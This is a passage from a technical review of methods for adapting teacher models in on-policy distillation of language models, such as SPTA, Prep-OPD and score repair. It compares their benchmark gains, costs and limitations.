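Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues at Samsung found the same effect in *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025). They trained a student with 300 million parameters on educational web pages, with Llama 3 8B as the teacher. Adapting the teacher took 50 billion tokens.

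| Training | Loss (lower is better) | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token training | 2.99 | 40.1 |
| Distillation from the original teacher | 2.98 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from the adapted teacher | 2.96 | 41.1 |

Without adaptation, training on the teacher's probabilities was hardly better than training on the raw text. The differences are small, though, and adapting the teacher took a lot of computing power. Training an 8B model on 50 billion tokens takes about as much as training this student on 1.3 trillion. That would be hard to justify for one small student, but a developer can reuse the adapted teacher for others.

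A method from continual learning adapts the teacher with much less computation. In continual learning, a classifier must learn new categories in stages without forgetting the old ones, and a saved copy from the previous stage acts as the teacher. Many such networks rescale their internal activations using averages from past data, and those averages no longer fit when the images change. *Adapt Your Teacher* (2023) updates only these averages in the teacher while the student learns the new categories. This consistently improved several distillation methods and added little computation. Sreenivas and colleagues suggest trying similarly light corrections on language models.

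A teacher fitted to good text in a domain may still score a student's writing unreliably. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) therefore first specializes the teacher to the domain, then freezes it and has it score text the student has written.

### Why fitting fails on the student's own text

The student's answers are the unfamiliar inputs in on-policy distillation, but going one step further and fitting the teacher to them would teach it to write like the student.

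In the earlier example, the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.1, for an advantage of −1.61. If fitting moves the teacher halfway towards the student, to 0.3, the advantage shrinks to −0.51. Once the teacher matches the student completely, the advantage is zero and the student has nothing left to learn from it, even though the teacher would look perfectly adapted by the usual measure of fit.

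Each next word in the new text is a reasonable target for training the teacher if people wrote the text, but if a weaker model wrote it, the teacher needs a separate signal of which continuations are good.

### Rewarding the teacher for finishing the student's answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, use correct final answers for this purpose. (They are not the Zhang, Yang and colleagues who trained students on the first part of each answer.) Their method, Student-Prefix Teacher Adaptation (SPTA), has four steps:

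1. The student writes four answers to each maths problem, and the developer keeps one at random.
2. The developer cuts that answer at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length.
3. The teacher continues from the cut eight times and gets a reward of 1 for each correct final answer and 0 for the rest. GRPO makes the better continuations more likely. Only the teacher's own tokens count in this training, so it doesn't learn to imitate the prefix.
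4. The developer freezes the teacher and uses it for ordinary on-policy distillation, with new answers from the student.

The teacher has no access to the correct answer and can't delete what the student wrote, but it can point out a mistake and continue differently. Distillation then uses the teacher's probabilities after the same kind of student-written prefix. If the teacher has learned to write "this step is wrong" after an error, it assigns less probability to tokens that continue the error, which discourages the student from producing them.

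The table shows how often two teachers reached the right answer on five sets of competition problems, before and after adaptation.

| Share of the student's answer already written | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | DeepSeek 7B, before | DeepSeek 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.99% | 54.39% | 46.63% | 49.14% |
| 25% | 32.76% | 50.46% | 40.32% | 44.80% |
| 50% | 28.91% | 49.88% | 37.08% | 43.36% |
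| 75% | 24.82% | 48.56% | 37.73% | 44.34% |
| 90% | 22.36% | 47.68% | 36.51% | 43.83% |

At half length, Qwen3-4B improved by almost 21 points, although its accuracy from scratch fell by 6.60 points. Its student, which had only been pre-trained, solves 12.49% of the problems. The student should score the same on average when it finishes its own partial answers, however long they are, because the result is an ordinary answer from that student. At 90% length, the original teacher was therefore only about 10 points better than its student, and the adapted teacher was about 35 points better.

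These scores don't prove that the teacher learned to find the student's mistakes, because an adapted teacher that ignored the prefix and solved the problem from scratch would also score about the same at every length. Such a teacher might give useful signals when the student should start over, but poor ones when a small correction would be enough.

### Were the student's prefixes necessary?

Zhang and colleagues trained a control teacher on whole problems, with the same settings and number of updates, to find out how much of the benefit came from extra reinforcement learning alone. The table gives the students' average accuracy after distillation from each teacher.

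| Teacher and student | No distillation | Original teacher | Teacher trained on whole problems | Teacher trained on student prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B-Base | 12.49% | 31.52% | 31.97% | 35.30% |
| DeepSeek 7B, DeepSeek 1.5B | 29.58% | 30.20% | 32.36% | 33.23% |
| JustRL 1.5B, DeepSeek 1.5B | 29.58% | 41.97% | – | 42.79% |

Adapting the teacher to student prefixes added 3.78 points with Qwen, 3.03 with DeepSeek 7B and 0.82 with JustRL, compared with the original teachers. Training the Qwen teacher on whole problems instead added only 0.45 points, so most of its gain depended on the prefixes. For DeepSeek 7B, whole-problem training added 2.16 points, so most of the gain came from ordinary improvement of the teacher. JustRL had no separate control because it had already been trained with reinforcement learning on whole problems, starting from the same model as the student.

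The JustRL gain could easily be noise, since it comes from a single training run and the student did worse on two of the five problem sets. For the DeepSeek student, choosing a different teacher mattered far more than adapting one. The student reached 41.97% with unadapted JustRL as its teacher, compared with 33.23% with adapted DeepSeek 7B.

Zhang and colleagues also didn't train a control teacher on prefixes of similar length written by the teacher itself or by an unrelated model. The teacher may have needed practice with this student's mistakes, or just with continuing any long passage from the middle. If practice with any long passage is enough, a developer could prepare one teacher for many students without collecting new prefixes for each.

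Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* Their method, Prep-OPD, also rewards a teacher for correctly finishing answers that a student has started. They adapted a 4B Qwen teacher to partial answers from a 1.7B student, then also used it to train a 0.6B student. The 0.6B student averaged 30.80% on eight maths benchmarks, compared with 29.64% with the best competing method. The two students belong to the same model family, so they may make similar mistakes.

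The main experiment used the 1.7B student, which scored 22.51% before training. In one version, the teacher only scored the student's tokens. In another, the teacher could also take over for a short passage when it was about to write a word that signals second thoughts, such as "wait", and no such word was among the student's five most likely next tokens.

| Teacher | Teacher from scratch | Teacher after student prefixes | Student, scores only | Student, scores and takeovers |
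|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80% | 53.66% | 39.96% | 45.33% |
| Trained on whole problems | 61.60% | 54.15% | 39.37% | 45.35% |
| Trained on student prefixes | 60.20% | 56.70% | 41.26% | 47.65% |

Training the teacher on whole problems made it better at solving them but hardly better at continuing the student's answers, and the student gained nothing. Training it on prefixes helped with or without takeovers. However, most of Prep-OPD's reported 8.28-point advantage over standard distillation comes from the takeovers, and adaptation contributes about two points. Ma and colleagues also put the adapted teacher into two other distillation methods, and it added about two points to each.

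A teacher's accuracy still doesn't fully predict what it can teach. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared teachers given additional reinforcement learning with teachers trained by the same recipe as the student. The teachers with additional training improved students even on a set of problems those teachers couldn't solve, while the same-recipe teachers didn't help even on problems they could solve themselves. So the student gains in the tables may come from something in the adapted teachers' probabilities that doesn't show up in their final answers.

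### Adapt once or follow the student?

The student changes during distillation, so a teacher adapted to its early answers may become less suitable later. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, the SCOUT method (Huang and colleagues, 2026) periodically retrains the teacher on prefixes from the current student. Prep-OPD adapts the teacher once, to the initial student, and then freezes it. SCOUT can adapt to new kinds of mistakes, while Prep-OPD requires less teacher training and produces a teacher the developer can reuse.

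The student's text does change quickly. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) saved prefixes from an initial student and found that 99.15% had become less likely after 40 training steps. This alone isn't a strong case for SCOUT, because the teacher needs to handle the kind of mistake rather than the exact text, and a student can change its wording and still make the same algebra mistakes. The student's predictions on the old prefixes had also moved only part of the way to the teacher's, with the average KL divergence falling from 0.774 to 0.448.

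Zhang and colleagues ran a second round with Qwen, using new prefixes from the trained student. The student's average rose from 35.30% to 36.57%. Both models also received more training in that round, so the new prefixes may not have caused the gain. A fair test would give a teacher the same amount of extra training on the old prefixes.

Other methods update the teacher more often:

- *PAST* (2026) adapts a teacher that can see the student's complete attempt, including what follows the token it is scoring. It freezes the teacher while the student trains, then starts a new cycle with new attempts.
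- *Residual Advantage* (2026) includes a version in which teacher and student learn from the same attempts at the same time. A checker's verdicts make tokens from correct attempts more likely under the teacher and tokens from wrong attempts less likely. Student accuracy rose further than with a frozen teacher, but the effect on coverage was mixed.
- *DualOPSD* (2026) updates the teacher from the changing student but keeps part of the original signal frozen, as a fixed reference.

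In distillation, the teacher scores text written by the student. *Residual Advantage* trains the teacher on the student's tokens, which is closer to that task than SPTA's training. SPTA rewards the teacher for text it writes itself and relies on this to improve how it scores the student's text.

### Repairing the scores without an answer key

A teacher that can finish a task from the student's position may still score the student's attempt badly. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, studied this in simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. They let a 9B teacher take over at points where the student's behaviour differed most from its own. The teacher finished the task more often than the student had, for example in 27.5% of science tasks compared with the student's 18.6%.

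Yet students trained on the teacher's scores often ran out of turns. Searching once more is usually a sensible next step, so the teacher gives it a good score each time, with no penalty for the turns that repeated searching uses up.

Zhao and Yu repair the teacher's scores in four steps:

1. The teacher takes over eight times from each selected point and plays to the end.
2. A check picks out the attempts that appear to have succeeded. It can be agreement among the attempts or an AI judge, so it needs no reward. The developer keeps points with enough apparent successes and selects the shortest one at each.
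3. The original teacher scores the rest of the student's own attempt with the successful one in its prompt. Having seen a quicker way to finish, it gives lower scores to hesitation and repeated searching.
4. A copy of the teacher learns to give the same scores without seeing the successful attempt, and the developer uses this copy for distillation.

This is a kind of fitting, but the targets are the teacher's better-informed probabilities rather than the student's words, so it doesn't train the teacher to write like the student. The training still uses some outside information about what is true, because the teacher observes the consequences of its actions during the takeovers.

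The table shows how often a 4B student finished the tasks. The teacher is the original 9B model.

| Task | Teacher alone | Student before training | Original scores | Repaired scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 63.1% | 43.4% | 65.8% | 81.9% |
| Shopping | 33.5% | 33.7% | 34.6% | 55.9% |
| Science experiments | 32.0% | 28.0% | 34.6% | 47.8% |

Across all 12 combinations of teacher, student and task, the repaired scores beat the best of three competing methods by an average of 12.8 points. Each result comes from one training run, but the improvement is much larger than in the maths experiments, probably in part because the teacher's scores had a specific fault that its own behaviour could correct. The method helps less when the teacher can't finish the task, and it could treat a mistake as correct if the teacher makes it in every attempt, because the attempts would agree.

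### What adaptation costs

In SPTA, the teacher writes 40 continuations per problem over five passes through the data, while the student writes four answers during distillation. When the teacher is also the larger model, preparing it can easily take more computing power than training the student. Zhang and colleagues don't show that preparing the teacher is a better use of that computing power than longer distillation or reinforcement learning on the student. Ma and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on the 1.7B student, which reached 30.75%, below the 39.96% from distillation with the original teacher. Their efficiency figures count only the student's training, not the teacher's preparation.

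Adaptation can also damage the teacher's other abilities. On one set of competition problems, AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B's accuracy when solving from scratch dropped from 72.08% to 59.58%. This matters even if the developer only wants a good student, because the teacher must also score the start of each answer, where its original probabilities were most reliable. The loss doesn't always happen. Ma and colleagues' teacher and DeepSeek 7B both got better at solving problems from scratch. Zhang and colleagues suggest including whole problems in the teacher's training or penalizing it for moving away from its original behaviour, but they tested neither, and they didn't test the adapted teachers on subjects other than maths.

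SPTA and Prep-OPD require answers that someone can check, which limits their use outside the supervisor's competence. If the answer key contains systematic errors, the teacher can learn them and pass them on to the student through thousands of token scores. Teacher correction doesn't use an answer key, but it needs trustworthy text, which may be just as scarce on questions nobody can answer.

Training a teacher on the student's work can pull it towards the student's mistakes. Rewards for correct answers reduce this risk because repeating a mistake usually earns nothing. But a teacher can earn the reward by reaching the right answer through a faulty step, and many solutions to olympiad problems with correct final answers contain such steps. Updating the teacher throughout training makes the problem harder to notice, because the teacher and student will increasingly agree both when the student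 is improving and when the teacher is getting worse.

A developer could tell these apart by repeating Ding and Zhang's test before and after adaptation and counting how often the teacher discourages a correct student answer or encourages a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues measured only whether the teacher's own continuations ended correctly, so their results don't show how much the scores improved.
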